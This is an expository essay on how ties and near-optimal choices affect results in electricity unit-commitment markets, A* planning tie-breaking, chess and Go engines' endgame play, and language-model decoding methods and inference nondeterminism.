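Programmes do not seem to have adopted lotteries widely. St-Arnaud and colleagues describe existing policies as all-or-nothing, because a single plan either includes a patient or does not. In 2026, Chang, Khare and Shmoys wrote that US organisations use integer programs that return a single plan. *Fairness Without Discrimination* proposes a method that might fit this practice more easily than lotteries would. The method estimates how often ordinary optimisation would include each pair and gives higher priority to pairs with a low chance of inclusion. In tests, it made patients' chances more equal without reducing the expected benefit.

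### Scheduling power stations

Electricity grid operators face a similar choice every day, but theirs affects companies' income. A power station may cost a lot to start, need to stay on for several hours, or be unable to run below some minimum output. In US wholesale markets, generators submit offers stating their costs and limits to an independent system operator. The operator decides which generators to run in each hour of the next day, and how much each should produce, to meet demand at the lowest total cost. Engineers call this the unit commitment problem.

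The operator has only a few hours to solve this very large problem, so it usually accepts a schedule with a small optimality gap. Sioshansi and Tignor (2012) point out in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?* that when a single utility owned all the power stations, such a schedule raised its costs only slightly. Now that the stations have different owners, an owner can be paid very different amounts under two schedules with nearly the same total cost.

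A schedule affects a generator's income by determining whether it runs and by affecting the hourly price, which all running generators receive. Under the usual rule, the price is the cost of supplying a little more power from the generators that the operator has switched on. A generator whose own schedule stays the same can therefore gain or lose money when the operator switches another generator on or off.

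Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, measured these effects with real offers from 276 generators in New England. The optimal schedule for a simplified version of the market cost about $8.07 million. They produced eleven other schedules with Lagrangian relaxation, an older method that schedules each generator separately against trial prices and keeps adjusting those prices. The eleven runs differed only in how quickly they adjusted the prices, and all the resulting schedules cost within 1.82 per cent of the optimum.

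A generator's payoff is its revenue minus the costs stated in its offer. Each of the eleven other schedules changed the payoffs of between 109 and 141 generators compared with the optimal schedule. The most expensive schedule affected 128 generators, while one with a gap of only 1.21 per cent affected 141. In one evening hour, the price under each of the eleven was more than $45 per megawatt-hour higher than under the optimal schedule. In most of the eleven schedules, one generator ran at the same times as in the optimal one, but the higher price turned its loss of $2,387 into an average gain of $479.

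Even the cheapest of the eleven schedules cost about $42,600 more than the optimum, so a complete search would have rejected them all. Branch and bound, the method that operators were then adopting, found five schedules within 0.005 per cent of the lowest cost before it reached the optimum. But these five still treated two generators with identical offers differently. The optimal schedule ran both, at a loss of $90.70 per megawatt-hour each. The average payoffs imply that the five earlier schedules each ran only one of the two, the same generator in four schedules and the other in the fifth.

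Operators soften such losses with "make-whole" payments, which top up a generator's revenue until it covers the costs in its offer. In the simplified market, these payments removed almost all the differences between the branch-and-bound schedules and the optimum. They did not do so in a fuller model of the New England market, where the solver found 38 schedules before reaching the optimum. Five of them show that a better schedule can change payoffs more:

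| Schedule, in the order found | Total benefit below the optimum | Optimality gap | Average change in payoff per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | $13,987 | 0.13% | $0.04 |
| 20th | $6,768 | 0.06% | $0.20 |
| 31st | $306 | 0.003% | $0.01 |
| 34th | $111 | 0.001% | $0.26 |
| 38th | $0.09 | below 0.000001% | $0.01 |

The 34th schedule is only $111 worse than the optimum, out of a total benefit of $10.87 million, yet it changes payoffs more than six times as much as the 17th. A schedule closer to the optimum therefore doesn't necessarily change payoffs less.

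Sioshansi and Tignor tested whether the daily differences cancel out over time by simulating a year of the New England market with four optimality tolerances, the loosest of them 1 per cent. Generators' annual payoffs still differed substantially. Peaking plants, which run mainly when demand is high, were the most affected. This could affect investment, because companies use expected income to decide what kind of power station to build.

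### Prices that do not depend on the schedule

Sioshansi and colleagues concluded that the problem would persist unless operators could find the true optimum. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs are more hopeful. In *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, they show that the earlier results depend on the usual pricing rule, and that other rules limit how much money can change hands.

Their example has five generators that must each produce either 25 megawatt-hours, at $15 per megawatt-hour, or nothing. Five flexible generators can each produce up to 25 megawatt-hours at $10, and five more can do so at $25. Demand is just over 225 megawatt-hours. The cheapest schedules use all the $10 power and four of the $15 generators, so five schedules tie, each leaving out a different $15 generator. A $25 generator meets the small remaining demand and sets the price under the usual rule. Each of the four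 chosen $15 generators then makes a profit of $250, while the fifth makes nothing. If the solver swaps one of them for the fifth, one company loses $250 and another gains it.

Now suppose the operator keeps the same schedule but calculates prices from the relaxation, in which a generator can be partly on. The fifth $15 generator could then supply the extra power, so the price falls to $15. All five $15 generators make no profit whether they run or not, and the solver's choice among them no longer affects anyone's profit.

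The same idea works when the schedules are not exact ties. Prices from the relaxation are the same whichever schedule the operator chooses. At those prices, a generator may earn less from its assigned schedule than its highest possible profit. The sum of these shortfalls across generators cannot exceed the difference in cost between the schedule and the relaxation. If that difference is small, no generator can gain or lose much when the operator switches between near-optimal schedules.

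Eldridge and colleagues turn this into a bound on the total redistribution, meaning the sum of all changes in generators' profits and in consumers' benefit, counting gains and losses alike:

redistribution ≤ 2(z − b) + 4(z − r)

Here z is the cost of the chosen schedule, b is a proven lower bound on the best possible cost, and r is the cost of the relaxation that sets the prices. An operator can calculate all three without knowing the optimal schedule. The bound is useful only if the relaxation is tight, meaning its cost is close to that of a real schedule.

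In test cases based on PJM, a large market in the eastern United States, average redistribution was 0.80 per cent of total cost under the usual rule and 0.01 per cent with a tight relaxation. In a smaller test system with 96 generators, it was 10.1 per cent under the usual rule, 2.28 per cent with a looser relaxation and 0.12 per cent with the tight one.

An earlier working paper, *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018), collected 100 schedules for a market with 1,011 generators. All were within 0.1 per cent of the optimum, the tolerance then used by MISO, the operator for much of the central United States. The most expensive schedule cost only $28,324 more than the cheapest, but under the usual pricing rule, consumers' total payments for energy ranged from $48.2 million to $55.9 million. With prices from the relaxation,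 they were $53.7 million for every schedule. The 100 schedules came from one continued search and may not be typical of all near-optimal schedules.

These pricing rules have drawbacks. In the five-generator example, the rule makes companies' earnings steadier, but the lower price also cuts each $10 generator's profit from $375 to $125. In the working paper, 43 per cent of generators could have made more money by departing from their schedule under the relaxation's prices, compared with 13 per cent under the usual rule. Their average possible gain was smaller, though, at $155 instead of $697.

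When Eldridge and colleagues wrote, US operators had only partly adopted such rules. All of them let some fast-starting generators influence prices in ways the usual rule does not allow. MISO's version mostly relaxed only generators that were already switched on, so its prices still depended on the schedule. A rule of that kind has no comparable bound, and in the 96-generator system it produced average redistribution of 25.1 per cent, compared with 10.1 per cent under the usual rule.

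### Why arbitrary choices invite misreporting

A company whose income depends on an arbitrary choice has a reason to try to influence it. An electricity company could misstate the costs and limits it supplies for the operator's model, or it could "self-commit", which means declaring that its generator will run whatever the operator decides.

In the five-generator example, a $15 generator that self-commits under the usual rule can secure $250 that might otherwise go to one of the four identical generators. But if all five self-commit, they displace some of the $10 power, and the total cost rises by $125, or 4.5 per cent. Eldridge and colleagues calculate that if each company chooses its best strategy given what the others do, strategic bidding raises the expected cost by 1.4 per cent. When the price is $15, a generator gains nothing extra by being chosen, and the strategic bidding disappears.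 Arbitrary selection can therefore also raise the total cost, because it changes the information the solver receives.

It is harder to tell how much of this happens in real markets. According to the 2018 working paper, self-committed and self-scheduled generators made up 78 per cent of those running in MISO and about 41 per cent of offers in PJM. These figures do not measure gaming, because many companies may commit or schedule their own generators because the operator's software represents their equipment poorly. Companies have distorted offers when payment rules rewarded it. JP Morgan's conduct in California led to a $410 million settlement, though that case involved side payments and not a choice between nearly equal schedules. The working paper also suggests that a company could legally challenge a schedule as arbitrary if it would have earned more under a cheaper one. Nobody had made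 that argument in legal proceedings by 2018.

Regulators could instead let each company decide when to run its own generators. European markets partly do this by requiring companies to build start-up costs and similar constraints into their offers. The operator's solver then has less influence over how much each company earns, but Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill (2011) warn that such markets lose efficiency because nobody coordinates the generators as closely.

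## How do ties shape what planners and game programs do?

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Its user describes the available actions, including each one's requirements, effects and cost. Many planners aim for the lowest total cost. Often several plans tie for it, and the search then determines which one the user gets.

### How A* search works

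A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael introduced in 1968, is a standard method for finding a lowest-cost plan. It records two numbers for every state, or situation, that it reaches. The first, g, is the cost of the cheapest known path from the start. The second, h, is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. Their sum estimates the total cost of a plan that passes through the state:

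f = g + h

A* keeps the states it has reached but not yet examined in a queue and repeatedly takes out the one with the lowest f. It then expands that state by working out every state one action away and adding the new ones to the queue. The search ends when it takes out a goal state. If h never overestimates, no other plan can cost less, because every state left in the queue has an f at least as high.

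*Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) quotes the 1968 paper's instruction to resolve ties "arbitrarily", except that a goal always comes first. Two common tie-breaking rules are first-in-first-out (FIFO), which takes the state that entered the queue earliest, and last-in-first-out (LIFO), which takes the newest.

Suppose roads of length 1 lead from a start S to three towns, A, B and C. The goal G is another 2 away from A or B, and h is 2 for both. G is another 4 away from C, where h is 3, a slight underestimate. Expanding S puts A and then B in the queue with an f of 3, and C with an f of 4. A and B form a plateau, a set of states with equal f. FIFO expands A first and returns the route through A, while LIFO expands B first and returns the route through B. Both routes have length 3.

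Here the tie-breaking rule changes the plan, though both searches expand two states. A tie-breaking rule can also change the search effort without changing the plan. *Expansion Counts under Standard A∗ Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (Fukunaga, 2026) describes a small grid where one opening from the start leads along a corridor to the goal and the other leads to a dead end. Among squares with equal f and h, FIFO enters the corridor first and expands 10 squares, while LIFO enters the dead end first and expands 27. Swapping the grid's rows and columns reverses the result. Both rules always return the same route because the grid has only one cheapest route. Fukunaga also proves that, of nine standard tie-breaking rules, none is always at least as efficient as any other.

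A planner can stop tie-breaking from affecting search effort while still letting it affect which plan is returned. Fukunaga shows that, under some standard conditions on h, multiplying h by a fixed number below 1 makes every tie-breaking rule expand the same states. With a multiplier of one half in the road example, f is 2 for A and B, 2.5 for C, and 3 for G, so both rules expand A, B and C before G. But A* keeps the first route it finds to G unless a later one gives G a strictly lower f. FIFO therefore still returns the route through A, and LIFO the route through B.

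### Actions that cost nothing

Research on ties in A* has mostly measured effort. Asai and Fukunaga tested several rules on 1,104 tasks from international planning competitions, with a limit of five minutes each. With one widely used estimate for h, the planner solved this many:

| How the planner breaks ties in f | Then FIFO | Then LIFO | Then at random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other criterion | 443 | 558 | 449 |
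| Lower h first | 558 | 565 | 559 |

All these versions guarantee a lowest-cost plan if they finish. Yet on at least 115 tasks, the choice between plain FIFO and plain LIFO determined whether the planner found a plan within the limit. LIFO does well without looking at h because, when a state and its successor have the same f, h falls by as much as g rises. Always taking the newest state therefore tends to lead towards the goal.

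Once the planner puts lower h first, the choice between FIFO and LIFO has little effect on most tasks. The main exceptions were two families of tasks based on industrial problems, where LIFO sometimes evaluated less than a tenth as many states as FIFO. Both families contain many zero-cost actions, which leave g unchanged and often leave h unchanged too. These actions can create enormous plateaus, where neither g nor h helps the planner choose between states. Asai and Fukunaga had pointed out this problem in an earlier paper, *Tiebreaking Strategies for A∗ Search* (2016).

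They argue that free actions are a natural part of many real problems. For example, a delivery company may want to minimise fuel, which only driving uses. When they changed the costs in a standard set of 20 delivery tasks to reflect this, the number solved fell from 13 to 8. The change doesn't always make planning harder, because it also makes more plans optimal. Of the 19 families of tasks they compared directly, 11 became harder and 5 became easier.

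Those extra optimal plans can include actions that don't help reach the goal. Suppose a van must take parcel P from a depot to a customer, and an unrelated parcel Q is also at the depot. Driving costs 5, while loading and unloading are free. The estimate h is exact, and the planner tries "load P", then "load Q", then driving. FIFO returns a plan that loads P, drives and unloads P. LIFO first expands the newest tied state, in which Q is in the van, and its plan then loads P, drives and unloads P. Both plans cost 5, but the second also takes Q to the customer's address and leaves it in the van.

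A* may expand many states even when its heuristic gives the exact remaining cost. In *Analyzing Tie-Breaking Strategies for the A∗ Algorithm* (2018), Corrêa, Pereira and Ritt ran A* with such a heuristic on a lift-scheduling task in which only upward movement had a cost. It expanded 349,108 states, but only 18 with a tie-breaking rule that also took account of the number of actions left.

In their tests on 620 tasks with free actions, counting steps had a similar advantage. Breaking ties by the usual h solved 237 tasks within five minutes. The best rule, which broke ties by a different estimate with 1 added to the cost of every action, solved 352. Without the added 1, that estimate solved only 251, so most of the improvement came from the added 1. The planner still ordered its queue by the original f, so the plans remained optimal.

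Another approach is to alternate between states near the edge of a plateau and states deep inside it. *A∗ Tie-Breaking Strategies in Fast Downward* (Franco, 2025) adds this method to Fast Downward, a widely used planning system. In a small example, FIFO expands 8 states to reach the goal, LIFO expands 11, and the alternating method expands 5 when combined with FIFO. It expands 11 when combined with LIFO, but moving the goal would make that combination the better one. No order can suit every plateau when the locations of the goals are unknown.

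### The order of actions in a planning file

In the van example, the planner tried "load P" before "load Q". If it tries "load Q" first, LIFO returns the obvious plan and Q stays at the depot. The arbitrary order of two actions in a file can therefore determine what happens to a parcel that the goal doesn't mention.

People usually write planning problems in a language called PDDL. The order of the actions has no meaning in PDDL, but planners can still be sensitive to it. Howe and Dahlman (2002) tested this in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* by shuffling the actions and their preconditions ten times for each task in a competition set, which gave 4,510 new problems. Some planners were more sensitive than others.

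Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test on 12 planners in *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*. They took 13 families of 20 tasks from a 2014 competition that rewarded speed and ignored plan quality. For each family, they made 50 files that differed only in the order of their contents. The planner Probe solved 104 of the 260 tasks with the best file for each family and 67 with the worst. It ranked eighth by its typical score, but a careful choice of files could have put it anywhere from second to eleventh.

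That range overstates the effect of ordinary luck, since it combines the most extreme of 50 files in every family. Still, a planner called Cedalion solved 144 or 145 tasks under the same treatment. Cedalion uses Fast Downward, which first sorts the actions alphabetically, and Vallati and colleagues suggest that this explains its stability. But alphabetical order is just as arbitrary, so renaming an action might affect such a planner the way moving one affects others.

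Vallati and colleagues suspect that file order matters mainly because it affects tie-breaking, but they did not isolate this cause. They also mention a cause unrelated to ties, which is that a planner saves time if it first checks the precondition most likely to fail. They found that the best file for a family allowed a planner to solve every task it could solve with any of the others, so file order seems to help or hinder a planner consistently across similar tasks. By contrast, some problems in the Gurobi bin-packing results described earlier were solvable only with certain random seeds.

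*The Energy Impact of Domain Model Design in Classical Planning* (2026) measures energy use instead and reports smaller differences. Reordering actions, preconditions and effects had a limited impact, although planners built with the LAPKT toolkit were sensitive to it in some families of tasks. All of these studies measure performance, so they cannot show how often a reordered file leads to a different plan.

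### Game programs in won positions

The ties in these planning examples are exact. A program that estimates its chance of winning seldom gives two moves exactly the same score, but a near tie can have the same effect. If the true difference between two moves is smaller than the errors in their estimates, those errors and the details of the search will determine the choice.

Leela Chess Zero, for example, is a free chess program trained with volunteers' computers. Its neural network gives each legal move a prior probability and each position a value, which is the expected result of the game. The program then runs simulations, each adding to a tree of possible continuations. At every step, a simulation follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions examined after that move. U is a bonus, larger for moves with a high prior probability and few visits so far.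 After the last simulation, the program normally plays the move it has visited most.

Suppose one move forces mate in 3 and another forces mate in 30. Both win, so a perfect network would give them the same value. In practice, their Qs might be 0.998 and 0.999, and the slower mate could easily have the higher Q. The prior probabilities and the order of the early visits can also affect which move the program chooses. The program can move a rook back and forth for a while and lose nothing by its own measure, provided the win is still there afterwards.

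Leela's users often saw play like this. In April 2020, Dietrich Kappe replied in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* that the program's endgame results were "quite good" but its aesthetics were not. He had written a patch for an older version that gave small bonuses for "pleasing" moves, such as pawn advances.

The developers called the habit "shuffling". Their post *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a third network output, "moves left", which predicts how long the game will last. They hoped it would lead the search to shorter wins. They also planned to use it in the training games, so that the network might learn not to shuffle even when the search ignored the new output.

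The search uses the prediction by adding a bonus to moves that shorten a winning game. *Hier ein aktueller Test von Mattblachess auf Discord*, a forum post about version 0.25.1, gives one set of values. On a scale where a certain loss is −1 and a certain win is 1, the bonus in a nearly won position was about 0.007 for each turn saved, up to 0.1. It applied only when the score was above 0.5. A bonus of 0.1 can outweigh a real difference in the chance of winning, so it slightly changes the objective that the program computes rather than only breaking ties.

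AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, similarly surprised commentators with seemingly bad moves that gave up points. Irpan (2016), who noted their surprise in a blog post written during the match, attributed the moves to the way a game program maximises its chance of victory. A commentary published by the Future of Life Institute gave the same explanation and added that a margin of half a point was enough. DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, had trained one of the program's networks to predict the winner, with no reward for a larger margin.

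This explanation covers two situations. In the first, giving up three points makes the lead safer, so the move scores better on the program's objective. In the second, every reasonable move wins, so the moves tie on the objective and the search picks one. A spectator sees a lost point in both cases. In the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a Go player proposed choosing the move with the larger margin whenever the chances of winning were almost equal, for example within 0.01 per cent. The player added that extra points could protect the program from its own blind spots.

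### Ties or mistakes?

Such blind spots are an alternative explanation for odd moves. Leela's developers described one in *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018). A tablebase is a database that gives the correct result of every endgame position with a small number of pieces. Version 0.17 could look up whether a position was won, but only right after a capture or pawn move, and it could not look up how to make progress towards the win.

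With seven pieces on the board and an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning, Leela might give away a piece to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won and that it therefore scored as 100 per cent. It then had to win without further help, and sometimes it drew or lost. Leela was correctly choosing the higher of two scores, not breaking a tie, though the sacrifice looks aimless. But the higher score was a poor guide to how well it could play the position on its own.

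Tablebases can also help separate ties from mistakes. In *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), Haque, Wei and Müller compared Leela's choices with perfect play in millions of positions with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, for example from a win to a draw, so a move that prolonged a won game counted as correct.

With a strong network and 400 simulations per move, Leela made no mistakes in about 54,000 three-piece positions. If it moves without making progress in such an endgame under these settings, it is choosing among moves that all keep the win. It still made some mistakes in four-piece endgames, including 423 in 4.7 million positions with a pawn on each side.

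Haque and colleagues traced some of these mistakes to bad evaluations. In one position with a pawn against a rook, two king moves won and a third drew. The network gave the drawing move a value of 0.91 and the winning moves values of 0.85 and 0.39. The search kept choosing the draw until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

The same complaint can have different causes in different versions of a program. In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, carldaman reported that Leela played an ending with an extra queen "in a completely aimless manner". Haque and colleagues tested a similar ending, with one queen on each side, in about two million positions. With 400 simulations, a weak, early network made 12,740 mistakes and the strong one made 36, so an odd move is much more likely to be an error if it comes from the early network.

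A choice that is harmless on one move can still prevent a win if the program repeats it often enough. In chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. A program could therefore choose what Haque and colleagues define as a winning move every time and still fail to win. They left for future work how often Leela lengthens its wins and whether it runs into this rule.

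### How later engines behave

Newer engines mostly avoid this aimless play because they take the length of a win into account. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, version 0.30 phased in the moves-left bonus smoothly and raised its default threshold from 0 to 0.8. At that threshold, the bonus mainly affects games that are nearly won, which makes it closer to a pure tie-breaking rule.

Stockfish, another leading chess program, scores a quicker forced mate higher than a slower one, so two mates of different lengths don't tie. According to the 2025 release notes for Stockfish 17.1, the previous version had already begun showing the full line to mate whenever it announced one. These features don't prevent errors in evaluation. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29 without search and found that each chose a move that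 changed the game's result in 1 to 2 per cent of positions. Searching only 400 positions removed most of these errors in the four types of endgame where they tried it.

Leela's users can now also change the search without changing the network. Leela Chess Zero's *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0* (2025) describes an engine that offers a choice of several search algorithms. If two of them pick different moves in the same endgame and a tablebase lists both as winning, the game's result did not determine which move each algorithm picked.

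## What is a language model maximising when it writes?

A chess engine scores moves and plays the best one it has found. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, given the text so far, but the software that runs it usually picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities. The software adds the token to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end.

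The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If x is the prompt and y the answer,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The rule that turns these probabilities into text is called a decoding method. It is the search procedure of a language model.

### Naming a city in two tokens

Suppose a user asks a language model to name an American city. The model gives "San" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "New" 0.4. After "San", it gives "Francisco" 0.55 and "Diego" 0.45. After "New", "York" is certain. The complete answers therefore have probabilities of 0.40 for New York, 0.33 for San Francisco and 0.27 for San Diego.

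Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Here it starts with "San" and returns San Francisco, which is not the most probable answer. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers at each step. With a width of 2, it keeps both "San" and "New", then compares the complete answers and returns New York. Larger problems have far more partial answers than any beam can hold. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that beam search consistently finds more probable outputs than greedy decoding but does not guarantee the most probable one.

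Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a lower value shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and software treats zero as greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before drawing, using methods such as top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable.

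Lowering the temperature can make the most probable answer rarer. At a temperature of 0.5, New York's chance falls from 40 to 31 per cent, because "New" loses ground at the first step. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that low-temperature sampling differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers, which would favour New York:

| Decoding method | New York | San Francisco | San Diego |
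|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 31% | 41% | 28% |
| Sampling after squaring the probabilities of whole answers | 47% | 32% | 21% |

### Three things called "the objective"

In a language model, the trained objective is a loss or reward, the computed objective is the probability score used in decoding, and the stated objective is the goal in the prompt.

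Developers first train a model on existing text, adjusting it to reduce a loss, the average of −log P for the token that actually came next. Many then train it further with rewards, for instance for answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, give a common form of this second objective:

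J = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, π the model in training and π₀ the model before this stage. KL measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets the penalty for moving away. The solution is a whole distribution of answers:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Even a model that optimises this objective perfectly will sometimes give answers with a lower reward. Answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had before. If every American city earns the same reward, the model in the example still names New York 40 per cent of the time and San Diego 27 per cent, so the earlier training determines how often each tied answer appears.

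Greedy decoding and beam search try to maximise the decoding score, which is the probability of the answer. The prompt may set a different goal, such as finding the cheapest flight.

Ordinary sampling does not maximise the model's training objective, the probability of the whole answer or the goal in the prompt. Training has finished, so nothing is reducing the loss, and normally nothing computes a reward. The software draws one token at a time without comparing the probabilities of complete answers. The prompt's goal affects the token probabilities, but no step in the sampling loop checks the answer against it. A model can list several flights and compare their prices, but it produces that comparison by sampling too. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that a scorer rates highest, so it does maximise the scorer's rating, but only among those n answers.

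Training can still make answers that serve the prompt's goal much more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model without post-training, continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with "George W." and then drifts into unrelated text about plant breeders' rights. A post-trained model replies with a full sentence naming George W. Bush. Training on rewards can also favour answers that already had a high decoding score. Karan and Du found that a model trained this way on mathematics gave answers concentrated where the original model's probabilities were highest.

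### When a better search gave worse translations

Machine translation systems of the 2010s searched for the translation with the highest decoding score, usually with beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search to test how well these systems succeeded. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one, just as branch and bound discards nodes that cannot lead to a better solution.

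They ran it on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English-German test set from 2015. BLEU, in the last column, scores a translation's overlap with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to a translation with no words. Even with a beam width of 100, the search missed the best-scoring translation for 53.6 per cent of sentences. With a stronger model, the empty translation scored best for 25.8 per cent of sentences.

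An empty translation can be more probable than a good one. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to ending immediately, and a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. The good translation's probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which is lower than the empty translation's 0.001. Beam search avoids the empty translation by accident. At the first step, ten other tokens are probably more likely than the end marker, so a beam of width 10 drops the empty translation before the probabilities of the longer ones fall below its own. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that the empty translation scored best for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

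These systems were supposed to find the most probable translation, but they worked well because their search failed to find it. People had credited the objective with benefits that came from the imperfect search, and much of the benefit came from producing translations of a sensible length. On about half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne made exact search return translations as long as beam search's, and both methods then scored 37.0 BLEU.

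### What should the search have been looking for?

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for an objective that beam search does maximise. For greedy decoding, which is beam search with a width of 1, their score is

log P(y | x) − λ · Σₜ (uₜ − mₜ)²

where uₜ is the surprisal of the chosen token, −log of its probability, and mₜ is the lowest surprisal available at that step. With λ at zero, the best answer is the most probable one. As λ grows without limit, it becomes the greedy answer. In the city example, San Francisco overtakes New York once λ passes about 1.2. A similar penalty on sets of partial answers gives beam search.

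They connect this penalty to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly across a sentence. An empty translation goes strongly against this preference because all its surprisal falls on one token.

The mathematical equivalence alone explains little, because a large enough penalty for departing from any procedure makes that procedure's output optimal. The experiments are better evidence. Widening an ordinary beam from 5 to 500 cut BLEU from 36.4 to 14.7, but BLEU stayed close to 36 when the search penalised high or uneven surprisal. Exact search with a suitable penalty also scored almost as well as the best beam search. But the two penalties that measured evenness most directly worked worst, so avoiding very surprising tokens may matter more than evenness.

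Eikema and Aziz (2020) reply in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the most probable translation is the wrong target. A sentence can have so many acceptable translations that each has a tiny probability, and they call the most probable one "essentially arbitrary". When they drew 1,000 samples per sentence from their own models, most sentences had no empty translations among their samples, and the rest had about 1.2 on average. The samples also matched the lengths and word patterns of human translations better than beam search output did. On this view, the models had learned a good deal about translation, but looking only at their top-scoring output hid this.

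Drawing one random sample is still a poor way to choose a translation. Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples and kept the one most similar, on average, to the whole set, a version of minimum Bayes risk decoding. An empty translation resembles few of the others, so it is not chosen. On ordinary test sentences, this method averaged 28.8 on METEOR, a similarity score, compared with 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for a single sample. It did better than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala, where training data were scarce, and worse for German.

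### Do instruction-tuned models still favour empty answers?

Better training may not remove the problem entirely. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfect model can give its highest probability to a bad answer. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad texts. Each bad text is then far more probable than any single good abstract, though sampling from the model would almost never produce one.

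They also ran exact search on 1,000 prompts with LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and with Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions that others had trained to follow instructions. The most probable answer was empty for 70.7 per cent of prompts with the base model, 16 per cent with Alpaca and 7.7 per cent with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco's empty answers came mostly from open-ended prompts, where probability is spread over many good replies. When their most probable answers were not empty, they were often good, although for 46 prompts Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output".

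Talwar, Nemeth and Moss found a similar contrast in 2026 without using exact search. They trained models to favour answers with a high total probability, in effect raising each whole answer's probability to the fourth power. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short answers. The instruction-tuned version improved, solving 78.4 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.4 per cent under low-temperature sampling. Earlier methods with the same target had avoided the collapse, according to Talwar and colleagues because those methods never reached the target, so weak search had again hidden a defect in the objective.

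Instruction tuning therefore seems to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. All these models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, whose rates could be quite different. The defect has little direct effect on chatbots because they rarely search for the most probable answer. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search.

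### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

At temperature zero the software makes no random draws, but the same prompt often still gives different answers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. If two tokens have almost the same probability, such a difference can change which one is more probable.

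A language model's answer to the same prompt can depend on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces this mostly to the size of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. Each core of the graphics processor can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but several cores may split a sum and combine the parts when it is small. This changes the order of addition, which can change the result. A common explanation is that the processor adds numbers in whatever order its parallel parts happen to finish, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results, which shows that this is mostly not the cause.

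Horace He asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In an agent, one changed token can alter the next action and everything after it.

The fix was to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that run on the processor, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later reduced the overhead to about 34 per cent.

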